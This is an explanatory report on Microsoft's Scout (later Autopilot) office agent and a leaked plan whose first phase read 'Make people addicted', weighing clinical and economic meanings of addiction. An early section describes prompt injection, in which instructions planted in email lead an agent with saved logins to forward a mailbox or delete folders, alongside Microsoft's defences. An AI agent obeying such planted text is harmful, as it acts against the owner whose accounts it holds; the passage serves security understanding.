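# Microsoft's leaked plan to "make people addicted" to its Scout AI agent

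## What Scout is and where it came from

Microsoft Scout is an AI agent for office work that keeps running in the background and acts without waiting for a prompt. On 2 June 2026, the day Microsoft announced it, the news site 404 Media reported that the first phase in an internal planning document for Scout was "Make people addicted". Microsoft said it did not intend Scout to encourage dependency, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal".

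In June, Scout was a desktop app that, outside Microsoft, only a limited set of corporate customers could use. It had not existed six months earlier. It grew out of free software called OpenClaw and a household assistant that a Microsoft veteran built in his spare time. Microsoft has since renamed the product Autopilot and moved it to the cloud.

### OpenClaw

An AI agent uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but connects it to tools so that it can open files, search the web or send messages, and keeps working until the task is finished. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs such an agent around the clock, with memory that lasts from day to day and standing access to its owner's accounts. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and was working for OpenAI by February 2026, according to GeekWire. UC Today's *Microsoft Scout and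 the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* reports that the project collected 180,000 stars in three months on the code-sharing site GitHub, where programmers use stars to show approval.

The standing access also worries security specialists. An agent that reads incoming mail will sooner or later open a message in which an attacker has planted instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from its owner, an attack known as prompt injection. This is more dangerous in an agent with saved logins than in a chatbot, because the agent can forward a mailbox or delete a folder instead of just giving a bad answer. Nadella had likened OpenClaw to "a virus" months before Microsoft launched a product built on it. In the spring, GeekWire noted, Microsoft's own Defender security team was still telling customers to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials"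 and to keep it off standard workstations.

### From Lobster to Scout

Omar Shahine began experimenting with OpenClaw at home early in 2026. He had spent nearly three decades at Microsoft, according to the *Press* page of his personal website, and had earlier managed part of its SkyDrive file-storage service. He called his assistant Lobster and gave it its own Apple ID and email address so he could text it from any device. According to Microsoft's interview with him on its Command Line site, he first split Lobster into three agents with separate security settings and tools, and had nine agents eight weeks in. They handled travel logistics and sent the family reminders.

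On 26 February Shahine demonstrated Lobster to Microsoft's AI Accelerator group. By 31 March he had a new job as the corporate vice president in charge of bringing OpenClaw and personal agents to Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel. The effort became known as Project Lobster, and its small team called itself Ocean's 11. Shahine wanted an agent that could help outside the office too. He told GeekWire that Microsoft's existing agents, Copilot Tasks and Copilot Cowork, could not order food for someone stuck in back-to-back meetings or move a call that clashed with a family dinner, because they did not work day and night with a view of a person's whole life. The product Microsoft shipped in June was much closer to a work tool than the agent he wanted.

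Jakob Werner, a Microsoft engineer, had meanwhile been building a similar program called ClawPilot, a desktop app meant to give any Microsoft employee a personal assistant that met the company's security rules. He joined Shahine's team soon after it formed. Microsoft describes ClawPilot as "inspired by" OpenClaw, while GeekWire describes it as based on OpenClaw. The title of the leaked plan, "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", combines the names of the two efforts.

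Thousands of Microsoft employees downloaded ClawPilot within a couple of weeks, and GeekWire reported more than 3,000 daily users on 1 May, up from 100 a week earlier. These users worked at a software company and were trying a colleague's invention, so the numbers are weak evidence of how an accounts department elsewhere would take to it, but they help to explain the team's confidence. Employees submitted so many code changes that the reviewers had to turn some away, including a few of Shahine's. Werner wanted the project to have what he called "gravity", meaning so much influence that people with new ideas would rather join it than start their own. He was talking about collaborators, but Shahine, in the same conversation, connected the idea to what product managers call user pull and mentioned the hundreds of messages he had received from colleagues and customers.

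Microsoft announced Scout on 2 June at Build, its developer conference in San Francisco. In the launch post, Microsoft presented Scout as the first of a new category of products called "Autopilots", always-on agents that have their own identity and act on a user's behalf.

### How it works

In June, Microsoft used the name Scout for two rather different things. In its launch post, it described an agent that spans cloud, desktop and web, takes instructions in Teams, and has its own entry in Entra, the directory where a company keeps its staff's accounts and access rights. The version customers could download ran on the user's own computer. The user signed in with a normal work account, and Microsoft said in its FAQ that the app could reach only the services and data open to that account.

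Scout has a separate identity for accountability. If software moves a meeting under an employee's name, nobody reading the log can tell which of the two did it. Giving the agent its own directory entry keeps its actions distinct in the log and lets the company decide which resources it can access. As a second safeguard, Microsoft's engineers treat the agent's container, the closed-off software environment in which it runs, as untrusted. They keep the login tokens and access rules outside it, and every tool call, model request and network connection must pass a check that the agent does not control.

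Once connected, the desktop app can read and draft email, manage calendar entries and Teams chats, and open files in OneDrive. It can also work in a folder on the computer, run system commands and operate a web browser. For questions that span these sources, it queries Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding relevant information in a company's mail, messages and documents.

Scout keeps a record of preferences and past decisions, which users can inspect in the settings. Werner wanted this memory to fade. In his design, a frequently used detail gains weight, while an unused one "kind of disappears over time". To illustrate the need for this, Shahine said he had once told ChatGPT that his daughter was 17 and his son 13, and a year later it still had them at those ages. Fading deals with only part of that problem, because a child's age that came up every week would stay in memory even after the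 next birthday made it wrong.

Users can extend the agent with skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file with a short description at the top and plain-language instructions below. Scout looks for new skills at the start of each conversation. Microsoft supplies a few, including ones for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but does not check the ones that users write. The memory and the skills both make the agent more useful the longer someone keeps it, and harder to give up.

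Two functions let Scout act while its user is away. "Heartbeat" runs one standing prompt, such as an instruction to triage the inbox, at intervals of 15 minutes to two hours during the working hours the user sets. "Automations" are separate jobs that start at a fixed time or when a condition is met. Both have stricter permissions than a live conversation.

Before a sensitive step, such as sending an email or posting in Teams, Scout pauses and shows what it is about to do. The user can approve it, deny it or choose "Always allow", which lets similar actions through without a pause. Scout sorts system commands into three tiers. It can run harmless ones, such as listing the files in a folder, immediately. It needs approval for others, such as publishing code, and refuses any that would wipe the disk. Microsoft ships the app with automatic approval switched off, so new users start with close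 supervision, which they can reduce by choosing "Always allow". To defend against prompt injection, Microsoft says, Scout tags emails and web pages as untrusted and treats their text as data rather than instructions. Users can also pause or cancel a job midway.

According to Microsoft's overview, the user describes a task, Scout selects tools and works through the steps, the user approves the sensitive ones, and the result appears in the conversation or in a folder. For example, a project manager could take one of Microsoft's sample prompts, "Prepare a brief for my meetings tomorrow", and schedule it to run at five every afternoon.

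The job starts automatically at five, even if the manager is away from her desk. Scout reads the next day's calendar and finds a budget review with a supplier. It uses Work IQ to pull up the related emails, chats and documents, including a Teams thread from last week that stopped before anyone settled the price. (Microsoft advertises Scout as able to catch stalled decisions.) It then uses the Word skill to write a short brief with the open question at the top, and saves it to her folder if she has allowed background jobs to write there. Another call overlaps with the review, so Scout also drafts a message to the supplier proposing a later time.

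Scout pauses there because the message would go to someone else. The manager reads the draft, changes a sentence and approves it, and Scout sends it. She has made one decision without doing any of the searching. But she has relied on Scout to find the right thread, and she couldn't tell from the brief if it had missed one.

### Who could get it in June

Microsoft offered Scout to selected customers in private preview and to organisations in Frontier, its early-access programme for business customers. Individuals could not sign up on their own. Once an organisation had enrolled in Frontier, Microsoft also required an administrator to set a policy in Intune, its tool for managing company devices, and sign a form accepting that Scout could send data outside Microsoft 365 to third-party AI services. Each user needed a business or enterprise licence for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and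 a GitHub account to which Microsoft could bill the agent's consumption. The setup guide also lists a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Anyone could install the app, but without all this the sign-in would fail with no clear explanation.

Users who got access found a fairly familiar chat window. TestingCatalog described a menu of models from OpenAI and Anthropic and a choice of personalities for the agent, which it considered a minor addition. Scout had no phone version.

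An employer therefore had to choose Scout before any employee could use it. "Your company essentially hires your assistant," Shahine told WIRED, in an interview quoted in Business Chief's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*. Business Chief also reported that a waiting list for companies would open in the last quarter of 2026, with no public beta before mid-2027. Other press accounts put general availability in October 2026. Microsoft's notice to administrators supports neither timetable. In the copy in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company promised only to communicate the timing of a broader rollout later.

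### From Scout to Autopilot

October passed without a general release, and by then Microsoft had dropped the name Scout. On 25 September it presented a new version of its Copilot app with three sections: Home, Code and Autopilot. In *‘A new OS for work’*, Constantin (2026) identified Autopilot as the agent "previously called Scout". Other evidence supports this. Microsoft had used "Autopilots" in June as the name of Scout's category, and GeekWire traced the September product to the same experiments with OpenClaw. Another small clue is that the Autopilot demonstrated at Ignite, Microsoft's November conference for corporate customers, was called Sebastian, and Shahine had been calling his own ClawPilot assistant Sebastien since the spring.

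Autopilot is Scout under a new name, but Microsoft also changed the product. Autopilot is a cloud service, so it can carry on with a job after its user has shut the laptop. Each agent has a separate identity and keeps its own memory and workspace. The user gives it a name, a role and a goal, and colleagues can address it in Teams and Outlook much as they would a person. This is closer to the agent described in the June launch post than the June app was. Microsoft is still worried about control. Jacob Andreou, one of its executives, said that the autonomy of a good long-running agent makes it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes how, at Ignite, an agent named Sebastian drafted 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them and placed them in a queue for its user to edit.

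Customers pay for Autopilot based on usage, on top of the $30 Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, so Microsoft earns more when people give the agent more work. This is part of a wider move towards usage-based prices for Microsoft's AI products, which Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*.

Few people can use Autopilot yet. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft planned a private preview for the end of September. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced on 17 November that Autopilot was starting to reach Frontier customers that day. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Office Watch, 2026) counted 215 new features at the conference, 76 of them generally available, and Autopilot was not one of the 76. It is unclear whether Microsoft will keep the June desktop app going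 alongside Autopilot.

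## What the leaked document says

No outlet appears to have published the planning document itself. The public has about 200 words of quotations from it and a description of the rest by two 404 Media reporters who had seen it. Both appeared on the afternoon of 2 June in *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to Its New AI Assistant* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026). Later accounts all seem to rely on that article, and several don't clearly separate the document's own words from other people's interpretations.

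### Title and authors

The document, "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", lists two authors, Omar Shahine and Jakob Werner. But The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan* describes a memo from Shahine alone. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, a follow-up from the same week, credits both men and an AI writing tool in one paragraph and only Shahine in another.

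According to a note in the document, the text was "co-created turn-by-turn with AI. Human verified every sentence." Working in turns usually means that a person asks a chatbot for a draft, then objects or adds points while the model revises it. Nobody has reported which model was used or which phrases it wrote. The model may have suggested "make people addicted" as a snappy heading, or Shahine or Werner may have typed it. The phrase's origin matters less if, as the note claims, a person read it and kept it, though it's unclear how closely that person was reading.

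It is also unclear who the document was for. The quoted parts combine a product description, flattering usage figures and a three-step plan, roughly what a team would write to win support from managers or colleagues. *They Said the Quiet Part Out Loud. Again*, a post on ppb1701's personal blog, says the document's writers sent it "to stakeholders", but none of the published quotations names a recipient. Rude Vulture's *Microsoft Has An Explicit Goal Of Getting You Hooked On AI*, which retells remarks by Koebler, reports that Microsoft employees who had seen the document flagged it to the press.

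404 Media gave no date for the document. The document describes Microsoft's ClawPilot pilot, which began in March, as under way, so it must date from between March and the beginning of June. The usage figures narrow this range a little.

### Phase one

The section "ClawPilot Overall Plan" lists three phases, summed up as "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform". The app is ClawPilot. A software platform is a product that other people build their own products on.

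Phase one is called "Make people addicted". In this phase, the team should "Continue shipping the standalone ClawPilot experience", which is a separate desktop app. It should also "Pilot the UX", or try out the app's design on real users, and win more of them. The team's other task is to build a "skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily". The document then adds, "This is already happening organically."

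Addiction comes up twice in the published text, in the name of the phase and in the summary of the whole plan, where an "addictive app" is the starting point. This makes it less likely that the word was just a careless choice in one heading, although a language model asked to summarise the plan could have repeated it from the heading.

The instructions use a different word, "depend", and apply it to skills and tools. Suppose a finance clerk has set up one skill to file her expenses and another to chase late invoices, and she opens Scout every morning because her routines are in it. The plan seems intended to produce this sort of daily use. The published quotations don't mention the devices that critics of social media complain about, such as endless feeds, streaks or constant notifications. But the quotations run to only 200 words, and nobody has said how long the document is, so this is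 weak evidence that the document leaves them out.

In the closing remark, "this" could mean the growth in users, the daily dependence, or both. On the broadest reading, the document reports that some of Microsoft's own staff already depended on the app, without a push from management.

Koebler and Maiberg describe the plan as one to addict people before rolling out additional functionality. That fairly describes the order of the phases, because new features come last. But phase one already includes building skills and tools, and a skill that files expenses is functionality, so the plan did not start with an empty product.

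### Phases two and three

Koebler and Maiberg describe the rest of the plan in one sentence, saying that the additional phases involve connecting ClawPilot to other AI tools and eventually adding new features. They do not quote from either phase, and nobody has reported the phases' names or when they were supposed to begin.

Koebler also discussed the document in *Google Employees Meme About How Bad Their AI Is*, an episode of the 404 Media podcast. Citing his remarks, Rude Vulture reports that the later phases were largely technical and covered integration with Microsoft's wider AI infrastructure, then an expansion to mobile and voice. This is plausible, since Scout had no phone version in June. But Rude Vulture is not a careful source. It quotes the design instruction as "polish the UX", while both 404 Media articles have "Pilot the UX", which means testing whether a design works rather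 than refining one already chosen.

Shahine's blog may be a better clue to the "agentic platform". In a post that GeekWire quoted in the spring, he described a team of agents working around the clock for each user, with a "Chief of Staff" agent, an executive assistant and a roster of specialists. A desktop app with a growing set of skills would be a first step towards that, but no reported wording connects the post to the plan.

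Others have guessed at the missing details. Miami Herald's *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent*, a story from TheStreet, links the platform phase to a software kit that lets outside developers write skills for Scout, which it reports Microsoft announced at Build. That does not fit well with the quoted text, which includes building up the skills in phase one.

### The intended user

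Shahine and Werner describe ClawPilot as an assistant "primarily built for knowledge workers", such as those in finance, legal, operations and HR. They say these workers "have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal", the text window in which programmers type commands. They promise a Mac and Windows app that "learns how you work, and acts on your behalf". It is meant to manage the calendar, sort the inbox, file expenses, prepare meetings and run recurring workflows.

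The list covers ordinary office chores, with none of the takeaway orders and family dinners that Shahine talked about elsewhere. It also explains why the document emphasizes skills. OpenClaw had spread among people who enjoy configuring software, but a payroll officer who would never open a terminal needs most routines built for her, or a very easy way to add her own.

The coverage often mixes this description with lines from a second internal document about ClawPilot. IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* quotes the second document's claims that ClawPilot "is not a smarter chatbot" and "keeps working when you are not watching". Both phrases fit the product, but neither comes from the three-phase plan, and 404 Media did not say that Shahine or Werner wrote the second document.

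### The claims about staff use

According to the document, more than 1,000 Microsoft employees were using ClawPilot, including chief executive Satya Nadella. It describes ClawPilot as "one of the most requested internal tools at Microsoft" and attributes its growth to word of mouth: "No formal announcement, no marketing, no org-wide push." Koebler and Maiberg also quote Shahine as saying the pilot showed "Daily Usage with High Retention" and intense use of chats, queries, workflows and skills. They write that he "adds" this, so it is slightly unclear whether the line comes from the same document.

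The document's figure of 1,000 users is well below the 3,000 daily users that GeekWire reported for 1 May, up from 100 a week earlier. The two numbers need not conflict, because GeekWire counted people who used the app each day, while the document seems to count everyone who was using it, on an unreported date. If the counts are roughly comparable, the number of users passed 1,000 in the last week of April, and the document's figure probably dates from about then. This inference is loose, because "more than 1,000" would still have been true at 3,000, and a count that included occasional users could have reached 1,000 sooner.

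The same arithmetic is relevant to the claim of high retention, which is the share of users still active after a given time. Of the 3,000 people who used ClawPilot daily on 1 May, at least 2,900 had not been doing so a week before. Retention at that point could be measured only among about a hundred early enthusiasts or a large group who had owned the app for less than a week. Neither group could show much about whether people keep using an agent for months. Shahine may have had better data by the time he wrote the line, but the published text gives no period or percentage.

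The "no marketing" claim also needs qualification. Microsoft may not have run a campaign, but Shahine, a corporate vice president, posted about ClawPilot several times on his blog and on LinkedIn, with screenshots, so colleagues could have learned about it from him. The document is the only source for the claim that Nadella was a user, and no outlet has reported how often he opened the app.

### Security as an open item

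Notebookcheck's *AI addiction is Microsoft's primary ClawPilot goal, leaked documents reveal* (2026) reports that the document presents security and compliance as important things "to figure out moving forward". ppb1701 quotes almost the same words, "things to figure out moving forward", so "important" may be Notebookcheck's own addition. Neither writer claims to have seen the document, and both presumably took the phrase from 404 Media.

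The phrase is uncomfortable in a plan for software that reads people's mail and was already on the computers of more than 1,000 employees. More charitably, it may refer to the harder job of meeting the rules of thousands of customers, including banks and hospitals, since Werner had meant ClawPilot to meet Microsoft's internal security rules from the beginning. The fragment is too short to settle which reading is right.

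That spring, Shahine acknowledged to GeekWire that making the OpenClaw-based products safe enough for companies had to come first. Microsoft had built Scout's safeguards by June, so the phrase reflects the team's progress in the spring and is a poor guide to what it shipped.

ppb1701 takes it as a ranking: "Addiction first. The locked doors later." But the quoted words do not put security in any of the three phases. Rude Vulture does report that security comes up only later in the document, which may be so, though plenty of plans leave the most difficult problem to the last page.

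### How one article became many

404 Media's article is partly behind a free sign-up. Without an account, readers can see the title, the subheading, the summary of the three phases and the name of phase one, but not the instructions for that phase. Other sites soon published those instructions openly. *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI* (Landymore, 2026), published by Futurism, reprinted them on 3 June. *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (Simons, 2026), published by Android Authority, had covered the story early that morning. Both articles credit 404 Media, as does IBTimes UK, and none of the three includes any part of the plan that 404 Media had not reported. The phrase "Make people addicted" may appear on several sites, but it comes from one source.

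Nadella may have come across the leak second-hand. His message to staff on Thursday 4 June linked to Futurism's piece, not the original, according to 404 Media. The Information obtained and reported the message, and by 5 June Kotaku was retelling the whole exchange. MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* wrongly says that The Information reported the plan first and 404 Media saw it afterwards, since 404 Media published two days before Nadella wrote his message.

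The wording changed with each retelling. The table compares the authors' wording with 404 Media's description and a later writer's version.

| Subject | Quoted from the document | 404 Media's description | A later paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the plan | "from addictive app to agentic platform" | Addict people, then roll out more functionality | Miami Herald: build the habit first, then "layer in the capabilities" |
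| Phases two and three | Nothing | Connect ClawPilot to other AI tools, eventually add features | IBTimes UK: link it with "broader artificial intelligence networks" |
| Nadella's use | Nothing | He is among more than 1,000 staff using it | IBTimes UK: he is among its "active users" |
| AI's part in the text | "co-created turn-by-turn with AI" | "some sort of AI writing tool" helped to write it | ppb1701: "Written by AI" |

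Most of these changes are small, but Notebookcheck's give a misleading picture of the plan. It reported that the document calls for a user experience that gets people addicted to the software "in order to be able to complete their daily tasks", and that functionality has only a subordinate role in the first phase. The quoted instructions differ on each point. Shahine and Werner wanted to pilot the user experience, but they expected the skills and tools to make people depend on the app. They wrote of people depending on it daily, not of people being unable to work without it. And since skills and tools are functions, functionality was central to the first phase.

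Kotaku guesses that people would instead become addicted because Scout would be in every Microsoft product. That explanation also fits the document poorly, because phase one is about a standalone app.

Other outlets have even claimed more about how the document came to light than 404 Media did. Koebler and Maiberg write that 404 Media had "seen" it. Landymore writes that the site "obtained" it, and IBTimes UK writes that the plan "surfaced online". TheStreet's story in the Miami Herald says 404 Media published the document, which would mean anyone could read phases two and three.

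## What "addicted" could mean here

Shahine and Werner do not define "addicted" in the parts of their plan that 404 Media has published. The closest they come is the instruction under the heading to build the skills and tools that make "people depend on it daily". But a person can depend on something without being addicted to it, and vice versa.

"Addicted" could refer to at least four things. Addiction in the strict sense is use that a person has trouble controlling and continues despite harm. A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little thought, such as opening Outlook when sitting down with the first coffee, and it may be harmless. Reliance means leaving a task to a tool, whether or not the person could still do it alone. Dependence means that doing without the tool would be disruptive or hard, with or without craving or loss of control.

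Researchers often mix these up too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some treated dependence as a synonym for addiction, others equated it with overreliance, and several didn't define their terms. One study of addiction included seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another, on dependence, asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", but someone might well agree because ChatGPT finds it quickly.

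### The clinical meaning

The closest recognised condition to software addiction is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) includes in its disease classification, the ICD-11. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, giving it growing priority until it displaces other interests and daily activities, and continuing or playing more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant impairment, for instance in family life or at work, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. Long hours are not a criterion, so a professional player who is well and wants to train all day would not have the disorder.

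No equivalent diagnosis exists for AI use. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more research. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) confirms that neither manual contains a disorder of chatbot use. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) said it was "far too early" to add one, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and few systematic studies existed.

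Researchers disagree about whether AI chatbot addiction is a disorder. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the whole idea of ChatGPT addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) accepts it and distinguishes escapist roleplay, attachment to artificial companions, and "epistemic rabbit holes". None of these seems much like using Scout to file expenses, although a user could presumably go down a rabbit hole in its chat window.

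Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, consider what it would take to apply the WHO criteria to generative AI. They want a high bar so that doctors do not treat everyday behaviour as an illness, and they regard the question as open. In one of their hypothetical cases, someone uses AI so constantly at work that they stop trusting their own judgement, become unable to do the job without it and perhaps lose the job. That would be serious impairment, but a clinician following the WHO list would still have to find loss of control, and a person can reach this point by calmly delegating work without losing control of their AI use.

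Nobody has reported a case like this among Scout's users. It would be early for one, since Microsoft's pilot began in March 2026 and its first users had used Scout for less than 12 months by December.

### The economists' meaning

Economists use a much broader definition. For Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. Past use has this effect by building up a stock. Becker and Murphy write the rule in continuous time, but it is easier to follow in separate periods:

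S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + c(t)

Here t is the period, say a month. A person consumes c(t) in month t and starts that month with S(t), the stock left by earlier consumption. A fraction d of the stock, between 0 and 1, fades each month, so next month's stock is this month's consumption plus what remains of this month's stock.

The equation only describes how the stock changes. Calling a good addictive requires a further assumption, that a larger stock raises the value of using a little more now. Grossman, Chaloupka and Anderson (1998) equate this effect with what psychologists call reinforcement.

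Suppose a woman takes up the piano. Half her stock of skill fades each month, so d is 0.5. With no skill she would practise 16 hours a month, and each unit of stock adds a quarter of an hour, because playing is more fun when it goes well.

| Month | Stock at the start | Hours of practice | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| 3 | 28 | 16 + 7 = 23 | 14 + 23 = 37 |

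If she carries on like this, her practice levels off at 32 hours a month, when the skill she gains each month replaces the skill that fades. She ends up playing twice as much as she did at first, and the increase comes entirely from her past practice. By Becker and Murphy's definition she is addicted to the piano, just as a smoker whose cigarette use followed the same pattern would be addicted to cigarettes.

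Becker and Murphy accept this consequence. They count music, jogging and religion among the things to which people become addicted, and separate harmful addictions from beneficial ones by the stock's effect on a person's wellbeing and earnings. The pianist's stock improves her life, while the smoker's damages his health and makes the next cigarette more attractive. They add that the pull of the stock is necessary for addiction but not sufficient, because a smoker who sees how each cigarette will harm him later may hold back. He is addicted only if the pull outweighs that concern, which is more likely in someone who cares little about the future.

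Scout easily fits this definition. Each skill a clerk adds makes her next hour with the agent more useful. Part of her stock is the skills and preferences saved in the software, and the rest is her knowledge of how to use it. Excel and nearly any other tool worth learning also fit, so if this is what "addicted" meant, phase one was a plan to make a good product.

The definition leaves out much of what people fear about addiction. Becker and Murphy's addict follows a consistent plan and would be unhappier without the drug. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that, in their model, a government has reason to regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to other people. The model is hard to reconcile with the fact that some smokers pay for help to stop.

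### A taste or a loss of control

One way to tell a strong taste from a self-control problem is to ask people in advance how much they want to use something, then compare their answer with how much they use it. The two amounts will be about the same for someone who simply likes Instagram. Someone with a self-control problem might plan on Sunday to spend 20 minutes on it on Monday, then spend an hour, although nothing has happened to change her mind.

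*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), a working paper that the American Economic Review published in 2022, defines addiction as this problem combined with habit formation, the economists' term for past use raising later demand. Allcott was at Microsoft Research at the time. The paper's model adds a temptation term, γ, to the value a person puts on each unit of use when choosing, but not when planning. If γ is zero and people fully account for how today's use will affect tomorrow's, the model reduces to Becker and Murphy's.

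To measure both parts, they ran an experiment between March and July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. For three weeks, a quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. 60% of participants could set daily time limits for their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately.

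The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after they ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Because the gap outlasted the payments, it is evidence of habit.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants had no financial reason to set limits, yet 78% set ones that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the function for three more weeks. Someone who just likes Instagram a lot has no reason to pay for limits on using it.

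From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use of these apps, about 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits because, in the model, giving in to temptation today also strengthens the habit and so raises use later. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits build and fade, as well as on recorded phone use. The participants were also volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic, and the surveys had guided them through setting limits. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same economists estimate that the effect ranged from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

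The same method would work for Scout, but the 31% figure doesn't apply because Scout has no feed and does much of its work unattended. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would rather not have it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use. They note that habit alone may be harmless, since it can reflect learning or investment. To test Scout, Microsoft could offer users a cap on what they could hand over to the agent next week and see how many accepted. Probably very few would accept a cap on expense claims. The "Daily Usage with High Retention" that Shahine reported doesn't show whether Scout is addictive, because a useful tool and a tempting one would both produce it.

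### Where the meanings come apart

The four meanings are easier to keep apart in ordinary cases.

| Case | Addiction | Habit | Reliance | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | No | Yes, if the driver turns it on even for the school run | Yes | In a strange city, more than on the way to work |
| A phone feed checked against one's own wishes | Possible, if control fails and real harm follows | Yes | Little | Little |
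| A human secretary | No | Perhaps | Yes | Often |
| An agent that files expenses unseen | No | Hardly any | Yes | Yes, if nobody else could easily take over the job |

Relying on an expenses agent is almost the opposite of compulsively checking a feed. Someone who cannot stop checking a feed may lose sleep over it, yet she would miss nothing she needed if the service went down for a day. A clerk whose agent files her expenses has no urge to open it and may not think about it from one month to the next. But if it stopped, her claims would pile up, and she might no longer know which receipts the finance department wants. Microsoft's later statement that its goal "isn't more screen time" does not rule out this kind of dependence, because it involves almost no time at a screen.

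A managing director may be helpless for a week when her secretary is ill, but nobody would say she was addicted to him. Most people would assume he was good at his job. They would think differently if he had deliberately arranged the files so that only he could find anything. She would feel no more craving than before, but she would have a legitimate complaint. Making someone dependent can therefore be wrong even without addiction, depending largely on how it is done.

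### "Depend on it daily"

The plan's phrase about daily dependence matches none of the WHO's three features. The published instructions don't mention use that people cannot control, that crowds out the rest of their lives, or that continues despite harm. "Daily" suggests a habit, or at least a routine. "Depend" could mean reliance, dependence, or trust, as when people say they depend on a bus.

If a finance clerk lost access to Scout but could still chase late invoices herself, she had been relying on it; if she couldn't, because only the skill kept track of who owed what, she had been dependent on it. Shahine and Werner wrote of building something that "makes people depend on it". The phrase covers both situations, but its grammar favours dependence because it presents the users' state as a result they wanted to bring about. People who can go back to the old way without losing anything do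 not depend on the tool in any strong sense.

Kotaku reached much the same conclusion in June, arguing that "addicted" here obviously meant dependent and that no one was suggesting people would sit at their desks for 18 hours a day, craving one more email. That is the most likely meaning, but Kotaku was wrong about how everyone had taken the word, because at least one Microsoft employee had read it more literally.

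### The employees' disagreement

Two unnamed employees gave 404 Media opposite reactions to the document, and IBTimes UK reprinted their remarks at length. One found the language "very troubling", saw more and more addiction to AI chatbots and agents, and called addiction "something no product should be making a part of its build strategy". The other asked whether being addictive wasn't the end goal of all software from all the major technology companies, and added that Microsoft was luckily "pretty bad" at it. Landymore describes staff as "mixed" on the language, which is fair, though two people are too few to show what staff in general think.

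The troubled employee's factual claim is stronger than the research supports. Vasiliu finds the evidence on compulsive chatbot use limited, because most studies collected data at only one point in time. But the principle does not depend on that claim. If the plan had really been to make users lose control and harm them, it would have been indefensible even if no chatbot had ever addicted anyone.

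The other employee's question suggests an argument, though they didn't state one. The argument is that all big technology companies want people to keep coming back to their software, and that wanting this is the same as wanting them addicted. Since the whole industry shares that aim, it is no reason to be shocked at Microsoft.

Companies generally want people to come back, but not always to use the product more often. The maker of a backup program wants customers to renew each year but would be happy if they never opened it. Payroll software is similar, since the employer pays and nobody wants the accounts department to spend extra time using it. Visits are a particularly odd goal for an agent that works in the background, so Microsoft might care more about how many jobs people give it.

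The argument's weak point is the step from people returning to software to their being addicted to it. The step more or less holds on Becker and Murphy's definition, because past use of good software does tend to raise later use. But that definition also covers piano lessons, and nobody would be troubled if a piano teacher hoped her pupils would practise more. The step fails on the clinical definition, because people return to a map or a spreadsheet for its help, and few would pay to be locked out of it. The argument seems persuasive only because "addicting" first means that people like to use the software and later takes on the meaning that alarmed the other employee.

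Even if every company did aim at addiction in the harmful sense, that would not make the aim acceptable. The troubled employee would have understated the problem. The joking employee seems half aware of this, since calling it lucky that Microsoft makes unaddictive products implies that addictive ones are bad for people. The remark sounds more like resignation than a defence.

### The case for product slang

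A better defence of the document is that the word was slang. People call a game or a television series addictive when they mean that they enjoyed it and wanted more, and a product team can easily adopt that compliment as a goal. Allcott and colleagues, who study addiction, acknowledge that people use the word informally and often imprecisely. "From addictive app to agentic platform" also sounds like a slogan.

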